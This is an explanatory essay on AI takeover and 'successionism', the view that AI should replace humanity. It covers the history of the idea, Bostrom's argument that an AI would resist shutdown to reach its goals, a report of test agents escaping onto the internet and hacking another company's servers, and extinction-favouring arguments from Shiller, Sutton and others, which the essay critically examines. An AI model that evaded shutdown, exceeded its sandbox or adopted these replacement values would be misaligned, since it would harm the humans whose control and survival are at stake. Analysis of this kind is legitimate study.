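# Could AI replace humanity or take over the world, and should it? The arguments and how seriously they are taken

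## What do "takeover", "replacement" and "succession" mean?

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could take over the world is a prediction, while the claim that it should is a value judgement. People who make the prediction expect AI systems to become capable of gaining decisive control over human affairs, and think there is a serious chance that some will do so, perhaps killing everyone. People who make the value judgement think a future in the hands of AI systems would be better than one in human hands, or at least no worse. Evidence about what machines can do is relevant to the prediction but not to the value judgement.

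Many people who predict that AI will take over or replace humanity hate the prospect. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that campaigns against building AI smarter than humans. They expect human extinction if anyone builds such AI with anything like current methods, and they want governments to act aggressively to prevent it. Others are more resigned than opposed. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big companies and expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, though he feared more that everyone might die.

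Approving of succession without predicting it is probably rarer, but it is coherent. A philosopher could think that a civilisation of happy, wise machines would be better than ours, but that no one will ever build one. Some people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, have argued both that AI will succeed humanity and that people should welcome it.

People can also change their minds about whether an outcome would be good without changing their prediction. *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, 2026) reports that on 3 August 2014 Elon Musk told his Twitter followers he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader" for machine superintelligence. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do.) *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports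 that by October 2026 he was willing to count that role as a possible success if superintelligence spread beyond Earth. But in a December 2026 interview, published as *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), Musk said he was still on humanity's team, though he again thought humans might be only the boot loader.

### Survival and consent

Five words are central to this debate, and writers often use them interchangeably. Two questions help to distinguish the words: whether humans survive, and whether they agree to what happens.

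| Term | Meaning | Do humans survive? | Do they consent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems gain decisive control over the world against the will of humans, quickly or slowly | Perhaps | No | AI systems seize power grids, banks and weapons and lock out the operators |
| Replacement | AI systems take the place of humans entirely, so that humans no longer exist or no longer matter to what happens | No, or only as bystanders | Perhaps | Machines keep factories and laboratories running for purposes of their own after the last human has died |
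| Succession | Replacement in which AI systems follow humanity as its heirs | No, or only as bystanders | Yes, in the gentler versions | A last generation chooses to have no children and leaves the Earth to its machines |
| Handover | Humans deliberately give an AI lasting authority over their future | Yes | Yes | Governments sign a treaty that makes one trusted AI the final authority on war, law and resources |
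| Disempowerment | Humans permanently lose the ability to steer their own future | Perhaps | Perhaps | Firms, courts and ministries come to rely on AI until no human body can change course |

The rows overlap because "takeover" describes how AI systems come to be in charge, while "disempowerment" describes humans ending up without power, however that happens. Kulveit and colleagues' *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a gradual loss of human influence over the economy, culture and politics that becomes "effectively irreversible". It is hard to say whether people have consented to such a loss, because they agree to each step, such as a cheaper accountant or a faster caseworker, but never to the overall result.

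It also matters who consents. If one company or government hands authority to an AI, that is effectively a takeover for everyone else. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to this point when he asks how far the plans of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and its rivals amount to "our AIs take over the world" with good intentions.

The word "handoverism" came into wider use in the autumn of 2026, and its users disagree about what it means. Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) defines it as the belief that humanity should give control to some all-powerful AI. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: 'Handoverism'* (2026) defines it as the idea that humanity "will, or should" do so, gently and by choice. The AI developer whom Teslo met expects this outcome but would prefer another, so he is a handoverist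 by Parekh's definition but not by Williams's.

The term "successionism" has the same problem. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) applies it to ideologies that present replacement by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. But calling replacement inevitable is a forecast, which even a determined opponent of AI could share. In the strict sense, successionism is only the value judgement that AI should succeed humanity, or that such a succession would be good. A successionist in this sense need not believe that it will happen or care whether anybody agreed to it.

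### The vocabulary of the prediction

Many versions of the prediction start from AI agents. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent pursues a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. For example, when a user reports a bug, the agent might open the files, change some lines, run the program, read the error message and try again. In this argument, the agent's goal is just the outcome that its actions keep steering towards when an attempt fails, whether or not it feels desire.

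Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, an agent might suppress an error message when its user wanted a working program. In a weak system this is a nuisance, because someone notices and corrects it. The worry grows with the system's ability and is greatest for superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bensinger and colleagues include economic, scientific and military abilities in their definition. A misaligned superintelligence could presumably foresee attempts to correct it and plan around them. Official documents tend to use the term "loss of control" for AI systems acting outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

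Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. This process might produce superintelligence quickly. Teslo, who wrote her essay three weeks after moving to San Francisco, found people there discussing recursive self-improvement as perhaps a few months away. Her account is better evidence of opinion in the city than of how close the technology is.

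An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Because the definition includes loss of potential, Kulveit and colleagues can count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if everyone goes on living in comfort. The term also implies that the outcome is bad. A successionist may agree that humans will disappear but deny that this would be a catastrophe.

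A person's "p(doom)" is an informal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It looks more exact than it is, because people have different outcomes and periods in mind. Bensinger and colleagues quote two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field. In one statement, he gave a 10% chance that AI would "wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". In April 2024, he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. The second figure has no date and only a loosely described outcome, so readers cannot tell from the numbers alone whether he contradicted himself.

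### From Butler to Bostrom

The prediction is older than the electronic computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, in which usefulness to humans plays the role of natural selection. Because people kept giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would become to the machines what the horse and the dog are to humans. He thought they would probably be better off, since the machines would look after the creatures they needed to repair them and build new ones.

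Butler ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. He wrote that anyone who called this impossible only proved that the servitude had already begun. Much of the letter is a joke, but Butler separates what he predicts from what he wants more clearly than many later writers do. He expects the machines to be kind masters and wants to fight them anyway. He reworked the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has destroyed its machines for fear of what they would become.

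Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, cited *Erewhon* in a 1951 talk. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen one another's wits, and that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". In a BBC broadcast that year, he added that even if people kept the machines under control by cutting the power at the right moments, humans would feel humbled as a species. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Historians still disagree about how serious he was.

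I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, described machines that, unlike Butler's, would not need people to breed them. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good concluded that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. But his argument doesn't establish how much better each new machine would be or how long each round would take, so the gains could be too small and slow to count as an explosion.

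Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the statement that human survival "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. It would be the last invention that anyone need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote Good usually leave out that condition, as the film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat also obtained a 1998 biographical note from Good's former assistant. In it Good, by then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and he now thought international competition would keep humans from preventing a takeover.

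Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, brought the idea to a popular audience in *March of the Machines* (1997). He thought machine rule was almost inevitable because commercial pressure and arms races would keep increasing automation, and machines that happened to acquire something like a will to survive would be harder to switch off. The publisher promised in the blurb that robots would have the brain power of cats within five years, but none did. One reviewer asked why Warwick continued his research if he believed his own thesis.

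The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the prediction much of its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's machine would take over without hating anyone, because control over the world would help it achieve almost any goal. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. The best-known illustration is an AI whose only purpose is to make paperclips. It takes over the world to get raw materials and to stop humans from switching it off before it has finished.

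In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers revolt, and in *The Terminator* (1984) machines hunt humans as enemies. These plots depend on human motives like resentment and hatred. Bostrom's argument requires no malice and no robot bodies, because a capable system with an internet connection could act by spending money, persuading people and breaking into other computers. To refute it, a sceptic has to show that AI systems would not pursue their goals so relentlessly, or that people could stop them if they did.

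Turing's estimate of a thousand years now looks too long. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, who campaign against superintelligence, puts the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos at the level of a nation state. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and broke into another company's servers, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

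## Is succession by AI inevitable, and would that make it good?

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing. In September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he argued in four steps that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable":

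1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton's conclusion is weaker than it first sounds because it includes augmented humans, people whose minds have been enhanced by technology, perhaps with brain implants. If the rulers of the year 2200 were our descendants with implants, Sutton would be right, even though no AI had taken over. The argument is also about who holds power, so it does not show that ordinary humans would die out.

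### Do the four steps hold?

The argument is right that nobody speaks for humanity, but it also assumes that countries cannot restrain a technology without a common authority, and sometimes they have. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union, despite their rivalry, both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Other treaties have failed badly. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons but secretly ran a huge germ-weapons programme.

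AI is probably harder to restrain than any of these, because it is so profitable and has so many peaceful uses. Even when rival companies want restraint, a government can refuse it. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the leading AI companies to slow down, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. President Trump dismissed it as a "SICK conspiracy" to benefit China.

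Amodei also warned in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. As Wright points out, people who say "we must build it before our enemies do" are assuming that somebody will build it. If enough people assume this, they all have a reason to race, which makes it more likely that somebody will. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) also sees self-interest in the claim that superintelligence is inevitable, since the people who make it present themselves as the only ones who can keep humanity safe.

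In the abstract of his undated talk *The future of AI*, Sutton urges people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and to seek decentralised cooperation. His argument relies on the absence of a kind of authority that he would himself oppose, so he is not a neutral observer on this point.

The claims about research are more secure. Brains are physical objects, so it should be possible to reproduce what they do in some other material, and there is no obvious reason why human intelligence should be the maximum. Patel gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go and then lost to its successor, AlphaZero. Go is an easy case because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear. Feedback in politics and medicine is slower and less clear. Whether researchers will stop at human level depends partly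 on what governments and companies decide, and therefore on whether anyone can restrain them.

The last step of the argument, from intelligence to power, is the weakest. In 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of his colleagues petitioned the American president over the use of the atomic bomb they had helped to build, and it made no difference. Chess programs have outplayed every human for about twenty years without gaining any power. Sutton himself told Patel that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs. The people who do control them got there through elections, armies and party committees, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that power goes to the most intelligent.

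A defender of Sutton could reply that the differences among humans are tiny and we should compare humans with chimpanzees. Humans decide whether chimpanzees survive. But a lone human in a forest is not much of a match for a chimpanzee. In the interview, Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt seals in the Arctic, and that people survive there because they copy what earlier generations learned. Sutton accepts this but considers it a small addition to trial-and-error learning. If Henrich is right, much of human power comes from sharing knowledge.

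AI systems might be very good at cooperating. Sutton imagines an AI that sends copies of itself to study different subjects and then absorbs what they have learned, although he warns that a returning copy could carry viruses or hidden goals. Thousands of cooperating copies could gain power much more plausibly than a single brilliant machine, but they would still need either a reason to seek power or people willing to give it to them.

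"Inevitable" is also a strong word for a conclusion that rests on four premises. Someone who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about a 66% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That is high enough to worry about, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the argument fails. Sutton sets no date, so his argument fits a succession in the year 3000 as well as one in 2030. The later date would matter much less to anyone deciding what to do now.

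### From "inevitable" to "welcome"

Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to think positively about it. He goes further in the abstract of his talk, writing that if AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton's pride comes from how he sees the history of the universe. He describes plants, animals and people as replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can make an intelligent child but can't explain the child's intelligence. He thinks we are now entering an "age of design", in which people make intelligent machines that they understand, and those machines then design others. He counts this as one of four great stages of the universe: dust formed stars, stars made planets,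 planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed minds.

Today's AI does not fit the story well. Engineers design the training process, but the process produces billions of numerical settings that nobody wrote and nobody can fully interpret. In this respect AI developers resemble dog breeders more than architects. Sutton thinks large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are a dead end, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. But those systems would also learn things no designer put there.

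Hans Moravec described AI successors as humanity's children. Wright quotes him writing in 1987 that machines would grow into something "transcending everything we know", and that humans could be proud to have them as descendants. He called these machines "mind children" and said this was why they alarmed him less than they alarmed others. Sutton makes the same comparison in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. Sutton asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing.

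But parents do worry about how their children will turn out. Patel told Sutton that the Nazis were human, and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would not want to hand over power to them just because they were our relatives. Most parents also expect their children to inherit their home after they die, and would object if the children forced them out of it sooner.

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as "Beff Jezos", appeals to physics. He helped start effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology, and especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. In a passage that *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes, he claims that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). In his view, life arose from this process and intelligence carries it further. One goal of e/acc is to speed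 it up. But a process isn't good just because it turns usable energy into entropy, since a forest fire does that too.

Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and that is no reason to approve of it. If succession were inevitable, trying to prevent it would be pointless, though people could still try to delay it or make it gentler. Verdon's position has a further difficulty, because his help is unnecessary if the universe will produce superintelligence anyway, and if superintelligence does depend on people's help, he has to explain why they should give it.

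The argument from "inevitable" to "good" needs a premise about value. Smallpox is a counterexample to the premise that whatever the universe tends to produce is good. A better premise is that the successors would be so much wiser or happier than humans that replacing humans would be worth it. Sutton seems to have something like this in mind when he says that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their replacement "would be OK". Google's co-founder Larry Page and the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella have made similar claims about the value of digital successors.

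Once someone accepts that premise, however, inevitability no longer matters to the value judgement. If the successors would be better than us, that is a reason to build them even if we could avoid it, and if they would be worse, succession would be a disaster even if we could not avoid it. The judgement also depends on which successors we mean. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit complains that successionists defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the form we are likely to get would be good.

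Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people". This humane condition is hard to reconcile with his forecast. If succession will happen whatever people want, it will be imposed on those who don't want it.

### Musk's bootloader

Musk posted in 2014 that he hoped humanity was not just a boot loader for AI, but in April 2025 he wrote that it "increasingly appears" that it is. Ginevra Lily Davis starts from these two posts in "The Silicon Man" (Arena Magazine, March 2026), where she argues that building superintelligence could be the meaning of human life. Carbon chemistry can start evolution unaided, she reasons, but digital minds run on silicon chips that somebody has to make. She concludes that carbon-based minds had to come first and that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

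If that sentence is meant literally, it misuses the theory of evolution. Davis compares humanity's purpose to that of a finch's beak, which is to crack nuts. But finches have those beaks because ancestors that cracked nuts well left more offspring. None of our ancestors left more offspring because they built a superintelligence. Even if humans do eventually build one, that would not make building it their purpose.

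Davis sees that a purpose is not enough. She borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which humans learn that aliens bred them for food. That would explain why we exist, but few people would accept it as the meaning of their lives. So she adds the condition that the superintelligence must be good, which she calls the "most tenuous" part of her case. She defends it by arguing that if some things really matter, a silicon mind should be able to discover them too, and if nothing matters, we lose nothing.

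A third possibility is that things matter because people care about them, not because of facts that any intelligent being would discover and act on. On that view, a machine that destroyed everything people love would destroy something of value, even though it had made no mistake. And even if there are moral facts that any intelligent being could discover, a machine could know them without caring about them.

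Musk returned to the subject in October 2026, just after Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Pearl (2026), in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that Musk adopted the term and agreed to put it in the name of one of his companies. When a user remarked that he had used the phrase since 2014, Musk replied that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

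*Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the reactions to Musk's post. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called it terrifying and said that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought that Musk had finally revealed his endgame. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, took him to mean that we are building a successor species. IBTimes UK gave a milder reading, that Musk had recast an old warning but was still concerned about AI safety.

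The post is compatible with either reading. Musk says what would count as success for a boot loader, but he does not say that humans are only that, or that they should disappear afterwards. As Davis notes, a computer does not necessarily delete its boot loader. The post was also a one-line reply in a conversation about branding. Still, Musk had dropped the regret he expressed in 2014, and because he runs an AI company, it is reasonable for people to take such a remark seriously. His statement in December that he was still on humanity's team counts against the harshest reading, though he could have changed his mind in between.

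### Who believes this, and why?

There seems to be no good survey of how many people think AI should succeed humanity. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, whom Landymore quotes, says that few people believe it but that they hold very influential positions. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, writes as a former believer and describes a small but growing chorus. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, says that the wider set of beliefs around superintelligence has spread beyond the fringes of the tech industry. These are all impressions, and journalists naturally write about the most striking individuals. Some of their evidence is also thin. Wright, for example, mentions that the investor Peter Thiel hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive, though Thiel's answer was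 yes.

Kulveit suggests why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but want to think of themselves as good. They may also be sad that machines will surpass them and afraid of ending up on the wrong side of history. Successionism relieves all of this discomfort by presenting the builders as heroes and the end of humanity as progress. Kulveit expects the pressure to adopt it to be strongest among people close to AI development. He admits that other, more common beliefs can also relieve the discomfort, such as "the risk is not that high" or "it's better if the good guys develop AGI".

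Kulveit's theory of why successionism spreads is plausible, but he gives no data to test it, and it would not refute successionism if it were true. People can believe something because it comforts them and still be right. One commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that it was bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had partly overlapping concerns about how ideas about AI doom spread. He does think successionism is false, but for separate reasons, one of which is that most humans want their own children to inherit the future.

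The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" is misleading because it draws attention to people who want AI to replace us and away from a larger group who want to replace us with transformed versions of ourselves. These people hope to merge with machines or upload their minds to computers. Torres's examples include Altman, who has signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain, and Amodei, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity "transcend its physical limitations".

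Torres is right that the two groups are easy to confuse, and Sutton's phrase "digital intelligence or augmented humans" covers both. But neither Altman nor Amodei has said that ordinary humans should die out, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say so in public. Torres infers this view from a forecast that enhanced beings would see ordinary humans as useless and in the way, and so would not keep them around for long. That forecast might be correct. If it is, someone who wants enhancement and sincerely expects both kinds of people to live side by side is mistaken about the future, but does not want to replace anyone.

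## Could AI successors matter more than the humans they replace?

The more serious case for succession does not need it to be inevitable. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A future is good because of the welfare in it, or because of something else valuable such as knowledge or love, and it makes no difference which species has it.
2. AI systems could have far more of this than humans could, using the same land, energy and materials.
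3. Therefore a world of such AIs could be better than a world of humans.

Welfare here means how well a life goes for whoever is living it. The conclusion is only about which world would be better. To show that anyone should bring about the better world, a successionist needs another premise about when people should give up something good to make room for something better. Many people who accept both numbered premises are unwilling to accept this one.

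### Shiller's case for extinction

The philosopher Derek Shiller supplies the extra premise in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). Under his Future Beneficence Principle, people should make later generations' lives much better when they can do so without giving up much themselves, even if different beings will exist as a result.

The last clause deals with an old puzzle. Suppose a country decides to burn all its coal. The decision affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so the people alive two centuries later are different from those who would otherwise have existed. They can't complain that the decision made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Yet most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller argues that if it is wrong to make the future much worse for our small benefit, we also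 have reason to make it much better if that takes only a small sacrifice. In both cases we choose between a population that is well off and a different one that is not.

He then assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that are like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, prejudice and ageing. Since the Earth's resources are finite and artificial creatures could live better lives on them, he concludes that "we should engineer the extinction of the human race".

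Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial children for company. He does not claim that anyone has a duty to take part, and he allows that people may have a right to have human children anyway. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life too, because there is so much suffering in nature.

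Shiller answers three objections. The first is that struggle and failure enrich our lives. He replies that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us the ideal amount of misery. If some failure is good for a mind, designers could include it, and could even make creatures that look for love and mostly fail to find it. The second is that we should improve humans rather than replace them. Shiller thinks it will be easier to start from scratch than to repair a body that nobody designed for repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another much more than humans do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

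That reply is a large concession, because if small human communities survive, humanity is not extinct, and the question becomes how to share the world with AIs. His assumption that designers could easily leave out human failings also looks optimistic now that developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing and can't simply pick their character. Shiller himself says that sceptics may read the paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that one of its assumptions must be false. Sceptics who read it that way still have to decide which assumption to reject.

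### Page's accusation and Faggella's successor

The best-known version of the argument is Larry Page's accusation that Elon Musk was a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a press account of the exchange, which took place at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015. Musk replied, "Well, yes, I am pro-human", and the quarrel apparently ended their friendship.

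Speciesism, a term from animal ethics, means giving less weight to a being's interests just because of its species. If an AI could suffer, it would be speciesist to ignore its suffering because it runs on silicon. But giving others' interests equal weight does not oblige anyone to disappear for their sake. I may think my neighbour's happiness matters as much as mine without owing him my house, even if he would enjoy it more. Alexander remarks that calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out would be a very strange way to use the word.

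Daniel Faggella, who researches the AI market, has built a small movement around the idea of a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decided the future of life. His two main criteria are that the successor must be conscious and that it must be able to keep developing new abilities and forms of life, which he calls autopoiesis. About 100 guests attended one of his symposia, held in a $30 million mansion.

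Sigal Samuel described an event held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025 in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience to think of consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. A researcher from a major AI company later told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs learn from human text and so the human spirit would live on. Preserving human text is not enough by Faggella's own standard, since a library does that without being conscious.

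Faggella's other terms are harder to apply. According to Shapiro, Faggella speaks of a duty to create a superior species and then step aside, and of "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life. It is unclear how anyone would measure potentia in a machine, or how much would be enough.

Samuel considers successionism highly influential, partly because staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium. But attending doesn't mean agreeing with the organiser. One speaker, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to be just a tool. On The Trajectory, Faggella also interviews people about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future, in episodes such as *Richard Ngo*. In another episode, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a worthy successor as a wiser civilisation, with AI as a set of tools that help people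 think more clearly.

### A small example

A simple example shows how much depends on whether AIs are conscious and on how one counts deaths. It splits the world's future resources into ten equal shares. Humans get 1 unit of welfare from each share, while AIs get 10 if they are conscious and none if they are not. People alive today need one share to live out their lives. The other nine can go either to later generations of humans or to AIs.

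The table compares the expected welfare in three futures. Expected welfare is the welfare the AIs would have if they were conscious, multiplied by the chance that they are, plus the humans' welfare.

| Chance that the AIs are conscious | Humanity continues | AIs inherit after today's people have lived out their lives | AIs kill everyone now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
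| 50% | 10 | 46 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 82 | 90 |

Because the AIs are ten times as efficient as humans, the two futures are equally good if the AIs have a 10% chance of being conscious. If they were a thousand times as efficient, a 0.1% chance would be enough. It is hard to believe that people should let humanity end for successors that almost certainly feel nothing, which is a reason to distrust this method when the promised benefits are enormous.

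Conscious AIs might also be unhappy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they feel nothing, a 30% chance that they are happy and a 20% chance that they are equally miserable. The peaceful succession then scores 1 + 27 − 18 = 10, the same as humanity would have scored without it.

The last column is disturbing because, at a 50% chance that the AIs are conscious, killing everyone scores higher than waiting for them to die naturally. A death counts only as lost welfare, and the AIs would get more welfare from the dead people's share than those people would have. Shiller's principle avoids this result by requiring that living people lose little, but a simple sum of welfare has no such condition.

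If we add a penalty of 60 units for killing everyone, that option scores −10 at a 50% chance of consciousness and becomes the worst one. But if the AIs were a thousand times as efficient as humans, killing everyone would score 4,940 and peaceful succession only 4,501. A large enough benefit outweighs any fixed penalty. People who think killing everyone would be wrong however happy the AIs were therefore have to treat it as forbidden, not just as a loss to be weighed against benefits.

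### Would the successors feel anything?

Consciousness is subjective experience, such as feeling pain or tasting coffee. Alexander thinks that if it disappeared forever, everything of value might be lost, however clever the remaining machines were. He writes that if we are lucky, consciousness comes with processing information, so any machine able to displace us would have it too, but if we are unlucky, only a few kinds of information processing produce it. He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

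Shiller replies that artificial parts are getting better at doing what neurons do. A creature built from the right arrangement of such parts should behave as we do, and for similar reasons, which is the same kind of evidence we have that other animals have experiences. This argument is decent for a close copy of a brain but weaker for a language model. A language model learned to write about feelings from people who had them, so it could produce the same sentences without feeling anything.

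The same problem affects tests for consciousness. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed asking machines about ideas such as reincarnation and swapping bodies, which a being with no inner life might find hard to grasp. But Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, point out that advanced language models could easily pass. Human books often discuss reincarnation, so a pass would show little unless the model had never read about it.

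Shiller accepts that it is "very reasonable" to think we can never know whether we have created artificial minds. He correctly adds that this objection does not answer the moral question. If scientists found a convincing test and the AIs passed it, anyone with no other objection would have to accept replacement.

### Loyalty, rights and consent

AI researcher Nina Panickssery also objects to replacing humans with AI, because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to strangers with similar qualities. She would not let anyone replace her relatives with smarter and kinder people. She does not claim that biological humans have more objective value than any possible machine.

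Shiller answers that such attachments also produce biases in favour of our own sex or race, and that we should try to set them aside. He has a point, since racists also say that they prefer their own kind, but not all partiality is like racism. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, though she may not steal the stranger's food. Refusing to build one's own replacement looks more like feeding one's child than like stealing, because AIs that nobody builds aren't deprived of anything. If conscious AIs already existed, humans would have to consider their claims as well. Panickssery's argument also gives people who don't share her feelings no reason to favour humans, and some people care no more about the humans of the year 12,000 than about machines.

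Alexander argues that the rights to life, liberty and property matter more than who is superior. He imagines a fleet of aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. They are more advanced than we are and presumably have hopes and dreams of their own. He asks whether we should stop them with a computer virus if we could, and bets that even Page would side with humanity. He also thinks that aliens who want to exterminate us are "not as superior to us as they think".

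A successionist can avoid this objection by insisting on consent, as Shiller does. But voluntary extinction requires almost everyone to agree, and to keep agreeing for generations. If 1% of today's eight billion people kept having children, that would be about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany. Someone would then have to either force them to stop or let humanity continue.

Extinction is also irreversible. At a 50% chance of consciousness, peaceful succession scored 46 in the example. Suppose people waited until they knew whether the AIs were conscious, and the delay reduced the welfare the AIs would have had by 1%. If the AIs were conscious, succession would still score about 90. If they were not, humanity would continue and score 10. Waiting would therefore average about 50, which is better than the 46 from acting now. A successionist could reply that we might never find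 out, or that a nuclear war might happen first. Those are reasons to look for the answer quickly and to prevent nuclear wars, but they hardly justify guessing about something so important.

### Is there room for both?

Creating new beings does not normally require replacing existing ones. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that making robots with some human qualities could give our own lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. Humans could have this comfort without being replaced, just as parents can have it while they are still alive.

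Shiller would answer that resources are finite. He is right about Earth, where data centres already compete with people for electricity. But Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. AIs would not need air or farmland, so if they could live in space, they could leave us the planet and give up almost none of the Sun's energy. Someone who wanted the greatest possible total welfare would want Earth as well, but by the same reasoning it was better to kill everyone in the example.

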